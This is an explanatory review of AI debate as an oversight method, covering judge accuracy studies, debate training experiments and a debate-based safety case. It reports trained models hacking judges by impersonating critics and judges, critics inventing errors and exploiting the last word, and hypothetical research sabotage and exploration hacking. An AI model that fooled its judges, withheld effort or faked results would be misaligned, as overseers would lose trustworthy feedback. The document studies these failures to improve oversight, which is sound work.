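Researchers score these tests in three ways that are easy to confuse. Judge accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right. The true side's win rate is how often a debater wins when arguing for the right answer. Calibration is how well the judge's confidence matches the results. When a well-calibrated judge is 80% confident in a verdict, the verdict is right about 80% of the time.

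When two copies of a model take opposite sides, the true side's win rate equals the judge's accuracy. In consultancy the two can differ widely. Suppose an adviser persuades the judge 90% of the time when it is right and 80% of the time when it is wrong. The true side's win rate is 90%, but if the adviser is wrong on half the questions, the judge's accuracy is only 55%. Unequal debaters cause a similar problem. If the truth wins 95% of the time when the stronger debater defends it and 35% when the weaker one does, and each defends it equally often, the judge's accuracy is 65%.

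A judge who claims certainty every time and is wrong one time in ten is accurate but badly calibrated. The Brier score reflects both accuracy and calibration. It is the average squared difference between the judge's stated probability of being right and the result, counted as 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better, and a judge who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

Someone who only wants an answer needs the judge's verdict to be accurate. A developer who plans to train debaters on the verdicts needs true answers to win more often than false ones, and a judge who stops at a chosen level of confidence needs that confidence to be well calibrated.

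### Debates about a hidden story

In 2023, debates between copies of GPT-4 did no better than consultancy. Khan and colleagues got a much better result the next year with the same kind of hidden story and a newer model, GPT-4-Turbo. For each turn, the debater wrote 16 versions of its argument, and a model that hadn't seen the story picked the most persuasive one. Khan and colleagues also used software to check every quotation against the story, and they told judges to trust only the verified ones.

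Human judges picked the right one of two answers 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after consultancy and 60% with no help. A model judge did so 76%, 54% and 48% of the time. When the model judge could read the story, it scored 92.5%, so debate closed about 60% of the gap between its scores with no help and with the story.

Some of the human judges could question the debaters between rounds, but this didn't improve their accuracy. That weakens one suggested explanation for why the human debates of 2023 succeeded where earlier ones had failed. Judges were better calibrated after a debate than after consultancy and, if anything, too cautious. They gave verdicts with at least 75% confidence on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were right.

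Khan and colleagues then held a tournament among 20 debaters, made from four models with different ways of selecting arguments. They rated the debaters with Elo, the chess rating system. Debaters earned higher ratings when they argued for the right answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive debaters. When copies of the same model debated each other, judges were more accurate if the model was more persuasive.

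With a lone consultant, selecting the most persuasive of many arguments lowered the judge's accuracy, because it helped wrong consultants more than right ones. If the gain in accuracy seen in debate holds generally, a developer could make debaters more persuasive and expect more accurate verdicts. The developer can measure persuasiveness without knowing any answers.

There are reasons to doubt that this result holds generally. The models had already been trained to favour honesty, which may have made them poor liars. The debaters could also prove that their quotations were real. Khan and colleagues point out that without such proof, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a story in which it was right, and a judge who couldn't read the text wouldn't know. When human judges picked the wrong answer, it was usually because the honest debater had argued weakly, often by choosing poor quotations.

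### Debates with nothing hidden

Kenton and colleagues tested in 2024 whether debate still helps when the judge can see everything the debaters see. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated questions from nine sets, and four models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, judged the debates. Three of the sets came with an article that only the debaters could read. For the other six, which covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, the judges had the same information as the debaters.

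When the article was hidden from the judge, debate beat both consultancy and direct answering for every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. Every judge did even better when it could read the article. On the text questions with nothing hidden, debate again beat consultancy. Compared with answering directly, GPT-3.5 was more accurate after a debate (p = 0.037), Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference, and Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro were less accurate.

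Kenton and colleagues suggest that Gemma 7B was too weak to benefit from the arguments, while Gemini 1.5 Pro had little to gain because it was judging copies of itself. If so, the two judges of intermediate strength are the best guide to scalable oversight, and they benefited little or not at all. The explanation is plausible, but four judges are too few to confirm it.

More persuasive debaters raised accuracy a little when there was a hidden article and hardly at all when there wasn't. Asking judges to reason in writing before the verdict didn't help and sometimes hurt, perhaps because their own reasoning displaced better reasoning from the debaters. Elasky and colleagues later found that the judges who gained from debate nearly always did their own checking, which seems at odds with this result. The judges of 2024 may have been worse at checking. Kenton and colleagues also suspect that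 ordinary training prepares models to answer questions directly but not to judge debates.

### Why consultancy is easy to beat

Debate can beat consultancy without beating direct answering, because a consultant can leave a judge less accurate than one with no adviser. A judge who believed everything a consultant said would be right only half the time, however much the consultant knew, because consultants are assigned the wrong answer half the time. If the consultant chose which answer to defend, the same judge would be right whenever the consultant chose correctly. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, therefore proposed open consultancy, in which the consultant makes that choice, as a stronger baseline.

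Kenton and colleagues simulated open consultancy by selecting the sessions in which the model was assigned the answer it would have given anyway. That answer was right for 88% of questions with a hidden article, 84% of text questions without one and 71% of questions with images. They simulated open debate the same way, with a second debater opposing the model's choice.

Open debate didn't make verdicts more accurate overall, and it made them less accurate on questions with a hidden article. Judges were much better at noticing when the model had chosen the wrong answer, but they also rejected somewhat more right answers.

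Whether it is worth giving an AI adviser an opponent depends on how often the adviser is wrong. Suppose the judge is right 90% of the time when an unopposed adviser is right and 20% of the time when the adviser is wrong, and that an opponent changes these figures to 80% and 50%. If the adviser is wrong on one question in ten, the opponent lowers the judge's accuracy from 83% to 77%. If the adviser is wrong on four in ten, the opponent raises it from 62% to 68%. The judge is equally accurate with or without an opponent when the adviser is wrong on one in four. In training, though, the adviser's mistakes matter most, because a judge who approves them teaches the adviser to repeat them.

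An online exchange with Roger led Kenton and colleagues to correct errors in these results. In it, Roger also objected that they were using open consultancy for the wrong purpose. He sees it as a way to find out what a model believes, and wouldn't expect it to catch the model's mistakes. He plans to train an adviser to be convincing and then simply accept its answers. Kenton and colleagues replied that they report the judge's verdicts because those would be the feedback in training.

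Roger's plan works only if an adviser trained to be convincing argues for what it believes. If a false answer is easier to defend, the adviser has a reason to choose it. Roger said he most wanted to see an experiment on whether this happens, and tests of untrained debaters can't replace it.

### People judging unfamiliar science

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports the largest recent test with human judges. It analysed answers from 507 people about ten scientific and technological topics, including nuclear fusion, quantum computers and supersonic aircraft. The debaters, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, had far more information about the topics than most of the participants, although there was no hidden text.

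Participants first said which of two general claims they believed, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. About half initially believed the false claim. They then chose between two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In one pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it funded exploratory research and concluded that such flights weren't viable.

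Next, participants read a debate with three turns of up to 100 words from each side, then answered again. In the supersonic debate, the honest side pointed to Concorde, which began commercial service in 1976. The other side replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. Each person judged only one debate. A separate group questioned a consultant who had been assigned an answer. Another group read a debate and then answered a question about a related subject.

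| Session | People | Right before | Right after | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 | 57, then 73 |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 | 58, then 68 |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 18 | 11 | 53, then 57 |

The improvement after debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028). Consultancy made people much more confident but no more accurate, which is a problem for a judge who uses confidence to decide when to stop. People who began with the false general claim improved the most after debate, from 20% right to 44%, while the others went from 62% to 70%.

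The result is weaker than the 16-point rise suggests. The debate group started well below chance by luck, which left more room to improve. With only 92 people, its final accuracy of 57.6% is too close to 50% to rule out guessing, and the final nine-point gap between debate and consultancy could also be due to chance. The better evidence is that 19 people switched from a wrong answer to the right one, while only four did the reverse. Accuracy on the related question didn't rise significantly, so it is unclear whether people had learned something general.

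People who were highly confident after reading a debate were right more often than readers overall, but less often than their confidence implied. Among all readers, including those in the group experiments, 61% gave the right answer, compared with 75% of those who reported confidence of at least 85.

### Panels of judges

Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges do better than one. They formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate, and worked out how each group would have voted. The majority was right in 31 groups before the debate and 45 after it. When they weighted each vote by the person's confidence, 33 groups were right before and 47 after. Weighted voting was the most accurate method they tried with people, at 65.3%, but only by two groups over a simple majority.

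Letting people talk to each other after the debate did not improve their accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

With AI judges, the results were mixed even without a panel. These judges started with much more knowledge than the human judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after it read the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. GPT-4o and two Gemini models barely changed. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 47.5%, about the same as guessing.

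To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, the researchers instructed some AI judges to believe the false general claim. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 4% to 20% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 17% to 6%. The researchers also told these judges to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons, but a judge that stayed wrong may have been following the instruction to believe the claim.

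The researchers then had panels of these AI judges discuss the debates. Some panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, and others mixed several models with different personas. In panels of copies, a judge who was alone or outnumbered with the right answer gave it up more often than one with the wrong answer corrected it. Mixed panels showed the opposite pattern:

| AI panel | Minority judges who gave up the right answer | Minority judges who adopted the right answer |
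|---|---|---|
| Three copies | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three mixed judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven mixed judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

Judges with the right answer were more confident than those with the wrong one, but they changed their answers more often. Carro and colleagues say this may challenge the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Another explanation they offer is that judges instructed to hold a false belief may have held it more firmly. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven judges from 58% to 64%, and only at that size was the difference between mixed panels and panels of identical judges statistically significant. Since the judges in mixed panels differed in both model and persona, either could be the reason.

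Forcing panels of three copies of the same model to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%. Designers who want several AI judges should therefore have them vote separately, unless the judges are different enough to correct each other.

### People with strong prior beliefs

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject many people have strong feelings about. Its judges were 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who assessed factual claims such as whether cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds, citing research that the judges didn't have, and the judges could ask questions.

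Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points both for people with mainstream views and for sceptics. Its lead over consultancy was 15 points in the mainstream group but only five among sceptics, because consultancy lowered accuracy by over seven points in the mainstream group and raised it by five among sceptics.

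The consultancy sessions had no opponent to protect judges from being misled. Judges who started with the right answer gave it up about half the time when the consultant argued for the wrong one. Those who started with the wrong answer switched 75% of the time when the consultant argued for the right one, so truth was more persuasive than falsehood even without an opponent.

The judges' Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, so judges who heard a lone consultant did worse than that. Even after debate, judges who were more than 80% confident were too confident. The judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment were underconfident, perhaps because they could rely on verified quotations.

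Rahman and colleagues also gave GPT-4o their participants' demographic profiles and beliefs and had it judge debates. It was right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the profile, and 69.8% of the time without any profile. The instructed beliefs in Carro and colleagues' experiment produced no such advantage over people, so building AI judges this way would be premature.

### How far apart the judge and debaters can be

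The 2024 tests varied the debaters' strength but used only a few models as judges. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had more than a dozen models take turns as judge and debater, on 20 questions from each of four sets. They compared each model's success in each role with its general ability, measured by how often people prefer its answers to other models'.

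On three of the four sets, more capable models were better judges but, as debaters, were no better at misleading a given judge. An adversarial method should produce this result, because each debater faces an equally capable opponent. On the fourth set, capability made little difference in either role.

Engels and colleagues then estimated how well a judge could supervise debaters rated 400 points above it, a lead at which people would be expected to prefer the stronger model's answers 91% of the time. They put the judge's success rate at 51.7%. Tossing a coin would get 50%, so the judge is providing practically no supervision. The other three kinds of oversight they studied scored below 14%, but a coin toss would get almost nothing in those.

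The estimate comes from lines fitted to a small number of questions, so the exact figure isn't reliable. It also accounts for a chain of supervision, in which each model judges a slightly stronger one and every step has to succeed. If two steps each succeed 80% of the time, both succeed only 64% of the time. The results suggest that better debaters do no harm but can't make up for a weak judge. That is less hopeful than Khan and colleagues' finding that better debaters make judges more accurate, and one of the four question sets was the one they had used.

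### What the successful tests have in common

The gains are largest when the debaters have something the judge lacks:

| Judges | What the judges lacked | Right without help | Right after consultancy | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, Khan and colleagues | The story | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, Khan and colleagues | The story | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People, Rahman and colleagues | The cited research | 61–63% | 60% | 70% |
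| People, Carro and colleagues | Knowledge of the topic | 41–51% | 49% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Carro and colleagues | Probably very little | 84–85% | 77% | 79% |

The judge must be able to use what the debaters provide, so a gap in knowledge isn't enough on its own. The small Gemma models failed at this in both 2024 and 2026. Elasky and colleagues proposed that critics must be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and this condition fits most of the other results. Claude Sonnet 4 already knew most of the facts in dispute, so it had little to gain, but it could still be talked out of a right answer.

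It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from the arguing. Rahman et al. and Carro et al. compared debate with one-sided advice and with people's first answers, but neither study gave people the evidence for both sides without the arguments. Parrish et al. made that comparison in 2022 and found that adding arguments to the passages did not help people answer correctly, so a plain list of evidence might have worked as well as debate in the other two studies.

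These tests also provide very little evidence about when a debate should end. The main experiments all used three rounds, and judges could not stop early or ask for more. Kenton and colleagues found no significant change in accuracy when they cut the debates from three rounds to one, but average accuracy can stay the same while later rounds correct some verdicts and spoil others, so this result doesn't necessarily favour very short debates. Carro and colleagues asked for an answer only before and after the whole debate, rather than after every round, so nobody knows which round led 19 people to correct themselves.

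The debaters also got no reward for exploiting the ending. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between simultaneous and alternating turns, so having the last word seems to have given little advantage to models that were only following instructions. It could give a much larger advantage to models that have learned from thousands of verdicts what a judge will believe when nobody can reply.

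## What happens when models are trained to win debates

Training models to win debates is a harder test of debate than showing a judge a transcript. An untrained debater roughly follows its instructions. Training reinforces whatever arguments win, and an argument can win because it is right or because it exploits one of the judge's mistakes.

A model can sometimes increase its reward faster by exploiting the judge than by getting better at the problems. Suppose a model gets 70% of problems right, and the judge accepts 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, which is 75% of all its answers. If the model improves to solving 75% of the problems, the judge accepts 77.5% of its answers. If it instead learns a phrase that makes the judge accept 80% of wrong answers, the judge accepts 87%, so training will favour the phrase. In a debate, a critic can earn a reward by explaining that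 the phrase proves nothing, but the critic can also learn phrases that exploit the judge.

### The first attempts

The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes an early attempt to train Anthropic's model Claude 2 to win debates. Two copies of the model argued about a story that the judge couldn't read. Each wrote a single argument without seeing the other's, because earlier models had failed to engage with their opponents. Training made the debaters more persuasive, but stronger debaters didn't clearly make the judge more accurate. The researchers also trained the judge on the correct answers, and its accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. Both figures average over the same set of debaters, so the gain came from the better judge.

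In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen and colleagues kept the judge fixed while training the debaters. The judge was a GPT-4-Turbo model they had already trained on human verdicts, and the debaters were copies of a small Llama 3 model. At each turn, the debater wrote two versions of its speech, and training moved it towards the version that left the judge more confident in the debater's side.

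On 433 questions about stories hidden from the judge, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with the models they were trained from, although the training did not reward accuracy. Training also helped lone consultants convince the judge more often, 50% of the time instead of 36%, but the judge became no more accurate.

The trained debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as they had before training. The consultants seem to have quoted less, and 98% of what they quoted in their second speeches was repeated from their first. When GPT-4o replaced the original judge, it ranked the debaters almost exactly as that judge had (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned the original judge's quirks.

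The opponent helped mainly by giving the judge a second argument to compare with the first, and rebuttals added little. The judge was right 68% of the time after hearing one consultant and 75% of the time after reading, side by side, speeches by two consultants who hadn't seen each other's arguments. A full debate raised accuracy only to 77%, and one-turn debates did as well as two-turn debates.

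### Training with and without a critic

When the story is hidden from the judge, debaters can honestly become more persuasive by finding better quotations. In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues tested training on mathematics problems where the judge saw everything. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students.

One model, similar in capability to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both proposer and critic. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stayed fixed. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems on its own. The debating model began slightly below that level and soon passed it. Both debaters could reason privately before they wrote, and the judge decided only whether the proposer's final answer was right. It voted eight times on each answer, and the average of those votes set the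 reward.

The researchers compared debate with two other kinds of training. In one, the same judge rewarded a proposer who faced no critic. In the other, an answer checker replaced the judge, which gives a rough ceiling on what the judge-based methods could achieve. Debate training itself never used the correct answers. The researchers used them only to measure the results on problems that the models hadn't trained on:

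| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy | Accuracy after the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 3 | 72.6% | Fell |
| Judge, with critic | 4 | 74.7% | Held steady |
| Answer checker | 1 | 77.3% | Held steady |

The share of the gap that debate closed is

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 45%.

That percentage is rough because the ceiling comes from a single run. If the ceiling were at the lower end of its 95% interval, 75.9%, debate would have closed about two-thirds of the gap. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because their calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

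### How long the judge's verdicts stay informative

Two percentage points is a small gain, and the researchers consider it less important than what happened to the judge. They tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely its verdicts follow the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Here TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, TN the wrong answers it rejects, FP the wrong answers it accepts, and FN the right answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

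Suppose 70 of a proposer's 100 answers are right. At first, the judge accepts 63 of the right answers and 9 of the wrong ones, for an MCC of 0.61. Later, the proposer learns to fool the judge, which then accepts 69 right answers and 27 wrong ones. The proposer's reward rises from 0.72 to 0.96 even though its mathematics hasn't improved, and the MCC falls to 0.20.

Training without a critic followed this pattern, except that the proposer got worse at mathematics. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy and the judge's MCC fell. With a critic, the reward rose less and the MCC stayed stable for much longer.

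A developer who has no answer key can't see when accuracy peaks. Without a critic, the developer would have to guess when to stop, and the rising reward would be a reason to continue. Training for too long did much less harm with a critic. But debate took longer to reach its peak, because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable and only about half of each batch trained the proposer.

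Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 that debaters might cycle between strategies during training. Kenton and colleagues looked for this by matching proposers and critics from slightly different stages of training. Both sides improved at first and then levelled off, with no clear sign of cycling.

Without a critic, the proposer learned to impersonate the other participants. One problem involved a secretary who always types the top letter on a pile. It asked how many typing orders were possible after lunch, given that letter eight of nine was already done. The proposer answered 128, overlooking that letter nine might also be finished, or might arrive later in the afternoon. It then added approving comments from an imaginary critic and an imaginary judge, and the real judge accepted the answer. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained such impersonation, and by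 60% nearly all did. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

When the proposer faced a real critic, it didn't develop these habits, although it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. Two attempts to protect the judge without a critic failed. Asking the judge to choose between two solutions led to faster judge hacking in mathematics, although side-by-side comparison had helped the judge in the story debates. Making the proposer write short, numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy and steepened the later decline, which suggests that easily checked steps are of little use if nobody challenges them.

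Models may also carry tricks over to new problems more easily than skills. Training on only a fifth of the problems lowered the reward on new problems much more with the answer checker than with the judge. The researchers' explanation is that mathematical skills apply to particular kinds of question, while a weakness in the judge can be exploited on all of them. A model could therefore learn a way to fool the judge from a few problems and use it on the rest.

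### Telling the critic to be honest

Kenton and colleagues tried two sets of instructions for the critic. Under the "Honest Broker" prompt, the critic's first duty was to the truth. It had to explain the one error that made the answer wrong, or confirm the answer if it found none. Under the "Incentive-Aligned" prompt, the critic had to present the strongest evidence against the answer. If it found no error, it had to tell the judge which part to examine most closely, without calling the answer correct.

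The critic earned a reward only for votes that rejected the answer, whichever prompt it received, and the reward mattered more than the prompt. Critics often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, and both prompts led to the same adversarial behaviour. The comparison is limited because only one of the four main debate runs used a different prompt, but the result is what one would expect given the reward. A rule that ended the debate when the critic conceded would have stopped many debates at the start of training and hardly any at the end.

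Some of the trained critics' objections were good. In one case, the proposer found the minimum of an expression using a value that no set of positive numbers could produce. The critic pointed this out in fewer than 100 words, and the judge checked the point and rejected the answer. Other objections were nitpicks, such as whether a problem was about real or complex numbers. These sometimes won a few of the eight votes but seldom a majority.

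Training also overrode some instructions to be dishonest. The researchers told some proposers to give convincing wrong answers, and one revealed this by writing, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Over time, these proposers stopped following the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as the others, because solving the problem was an easier way to win. Critics told to mislead a weakened judge kept inventing errors, since the reward didn't discourage it. The researchers call this a mild test, because a model with dishonest habits from earlier training might be harder to correct than one following a prompt.

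They also kept the proposer fixed and used the answer key to reward critics for the truth. A critic rewarded for classifying answers correctly learned to do it reasonably well. A critic rewarded for leading the judge to the right verdict improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was hard to sway or its votes were too noisy to learn from. So even with known answers to train on, a critic that can recognise the truth may struggle to convince a weak judge of it.

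In a post about the results, Kenton and colleagues accept that the critic may lie, because they need only the proposer to be truthful. After training, they keep only the proposer's first answer and discard the rest of the debate, so the critic matters only for the pressure it puts on that answer. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer, who argues the client's case whether or not the client is guilty.

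That is reasonable if debate is only a training method, but it would not suit a person who wanted to learn from reading the debate. Since the same model plays both roles, about half of its training rewards it for attacking answers whether or not they are right. Accuracy on mathematics problems can't show whether that makes the model less honest elsewhere.

### An extra turn for a weaker judge

In preliminary runs with the standard judge, adding a rebuttal from the proposer did not help. To see whether a weaker judge would need one, Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words, so that it could no longer solve most problems on its own.

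The judge's verdicts then held up best when the proposer could answer the critique, less well with only a critique, and worst with no critic. The proposer's accuracy followed the same order. With a rebuttal, it nearly matched its level under the standard judge without a rebuttal. The weakened judge's MCC started lower than the standard judge's but declined at about the same rate.

The critics facing this judge mainly bluffed. They made up quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem. The proposer could correct this in a rebuttal, but it also learned to answer with capital letters and accusations. Even so, the judge seemed to pay more attention to the mathematics.

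This is some of the best evidence that a longer debate can help a judge who can't check an objection alone. But the rebuttal also gave the proposer the last word, so the experiment can't show whether the proposer benefited from the extra turn or from speaking last.

### A word limit as a stopping rule inside a turn

These results all depended on the word limit. The researchers added it after early runs, in which long-winded critics won almost every debate and the proposer's accuracy collapsed.

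Kenton and colleagues then tried caps of 50, 100 and 150 words on critiques and rebuttals, with a penalty that grew with each word over the cap. Training was similar under all three caps, as was peak accuracy. The cap works as a stopping rule within a turn, limiting how much the critic writes just as a preset number of turns limits how long the debate runs.

The cap took away the advantage of length, but the critic could still think as much as before because its private reasoning was not capped. A critic that has found a specific error can often name it in a sentence or two, so a short limit is only a small handicap.

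Some errors take longer to explain than the 150-word cap allows. If a proof fails because of a subtle assumption, the critic may have room to assert this but not to demonstrate it. The judge then has to take the critic's word for it or accept the wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues consider this a serious drawback and hope that different protocols or better instructions for the judge could make the cap unnecessary.

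The critic could explain a difficult error over several short turns, with a reply after each. This format would give the critic more room without allowing one long speech, but it might just create more chances to mislead. The researchers tested nothing longer than a critique and a single rebuttal.

A word limit doesn't remove the judge's other weaknesses either. With a 150-word limit, critics used more bold text and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the debate, although the proposer's accuracy stayed stable. Kenton and colleagues think the critic has a built-in advantage because it reads the solution before choosing its attack, while the proposer has to prepare for every possible attack.

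### Critics that learned to object to everything

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with another debate-training experiment from 2026, in which the critics did learn to hack the judge. Copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model debated competition mathematics, and the main judge was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model.

The proposer's answers became more accurate. With the Llama judge, training through debate did better than training without a critic and worse than training with an answer checker. But in four-turn debates, the judge's accuracy dropped sharply after the first 50 training steps because it rejected more and more correct answers. The critics had learned to condemn every solution in strong language, for example by saying that a correct answer fell short of a complete proof.

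In these four-turn debates, the critic also spoke last. It learned to say in its first turn that the solution seemed correct, then call it wrong in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. Untrained debaters had gained little from speaking last, but the trained critic's whole strategy depended on it.

The proposer could improve while the judge got worse because the proposer needs only a better chance of winning with a right answer than with a wrong one. A judge that accepts 20% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones is terrible, but being right still makes the proposer four times as likely to win. If both figures fell to 1%, the proposer would learn nothing. This may have happened in the early runs without a word limit, where accuracy collapsed.

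There are several possible reasons why the two experiments turned out differently:

- **Easier problems.** Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model could already solve most of its problems before training. If 90% of answers are right, a critic that objects only to real errors can win at most 10% of debates, so it has more to gain from inventing errors.
- **A weaker judge.** The Llama judge gave in to emotive language. A stronger judge slowed the problem but didn't prevent it.
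- **The last word.** The critic spoke last in the four-turn debates, but it also spoke last in the successful two-turn debates with the Gemini models. This can explain the late reversal but not the whole difference.
- **Longer critiques.** The Qwen critics could write up to 768 tokens at a time, several times the length of a 150-word critique.

The length of the critiques is probably the most important difference. When the Gemini critics had no word limit, they also dominated the debate, even though the problems were harder and the judge was the same one that later did well. The other differences may have made the Qwen critics' task easier, but the evidence doesn't separate their effects, and the published Qwen results come from one run of each kind.

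Designers could penalise a critic when the proposer shows that its objection was false, or have both sides write their final statements at once. No training results support either change yet. A simpler option is not to train the critic. In an experiment with Sonnet 4.6 that imitated training by selecting from 50 samples, a fixed critic worked about as well as one selected to win. But Kenton and colleagues found in early training runs that fixed critics did no better than no critic. A model in real training can find tricks that would almost never appear among 50 samples, so a critic that can't adapt may fall behind.

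### What a safety case needs from training

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute outline one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company. Their main worry is that the system might sabotage the research, for example by faking results. The argument has four claims:

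1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, where neither could do much better with any other strategy.
2. Near any such equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. That share stays small while the system is in use, because debate and training continue.
4. The system can't cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

The first claim needs more than evidence that the debaters have stopped improving. They might be stuck with mediocre strategies, or one of them might be avoiding a strategy so that training can't reinforce it (exploration hacking). For example, a critic might know an excellent objection but never raise it, to keep people from learning about it. Its win rate would level off just as if it had run out of good objections.

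Buhl and colleagues suggest training the critic further while keeping the proposer fixed. If the proposer's reward doesn't fall, the proposer probably wasn't holding back better play. But this test needs a judge that is hard to fool, since a critic could also lower the proposer's reward by finding a new way to trick the judge. The levelling off that Kenton and colleagues saw is weak evidence for the first claim, because they compared each debater only with opponents from nearby stages of training.

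The second claim requires rules that reward true answers, a judge without large systematic errors, and a protocol that can handle obfuscated arguments. Buhl and colleagues have prover-estimator debate in mind for the protocol. Guan and Hou trained language models on that protocol in *When Debate Fails* and studied how its incentives can go wrong even when the rewards are designed to match the theory.

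Even at its peak, the proposer in the Gemini experiment got about a quarter of its answers wrong. Many of those errors probably reflect a lack of skill, since the model trained with the answer checker was wrong almost as often. But under the safety case, any wrong answer is an error, whatever its cause, so training would have to produce a far more reliable system.

For the third claim, the developer would put every answer and action through a debate and retrain the system at regular intervals. That is safe only if more training doesn't make the system worse. The Gemini results are encouraging because accuracy held steady with a critic and fell without one. But they cover only one kind of mathematics problem, and a deployed system would keep getting new kinds of tasks.

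The fourth claim depends on how many bad actions it takes to do serious damage. Suppose a research project involves 1,000 actions, and sabotage requires at least ten bad ones. If each action independently has a 0.1% chance of being bad, the chance of reaching ten is about one in nine million. If each has a 1% chance, it is more than half.

A system trying to cause harm would concentrate its errors in the cases where they did the most damage and the judge was least likely to notice. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume that every remaining error is as harmful as possible. They confine the system to an offline data centre, reset it after each project so that errors can't build up, and use its paper only if the paper passes several separate debates. Even with these precautions, the argument fails where one or two errors would be catastrophic. Even for the safer setting, they don't think a developer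 could yet make a strong case, partly because nobody knows how to rule out exploration hacking.
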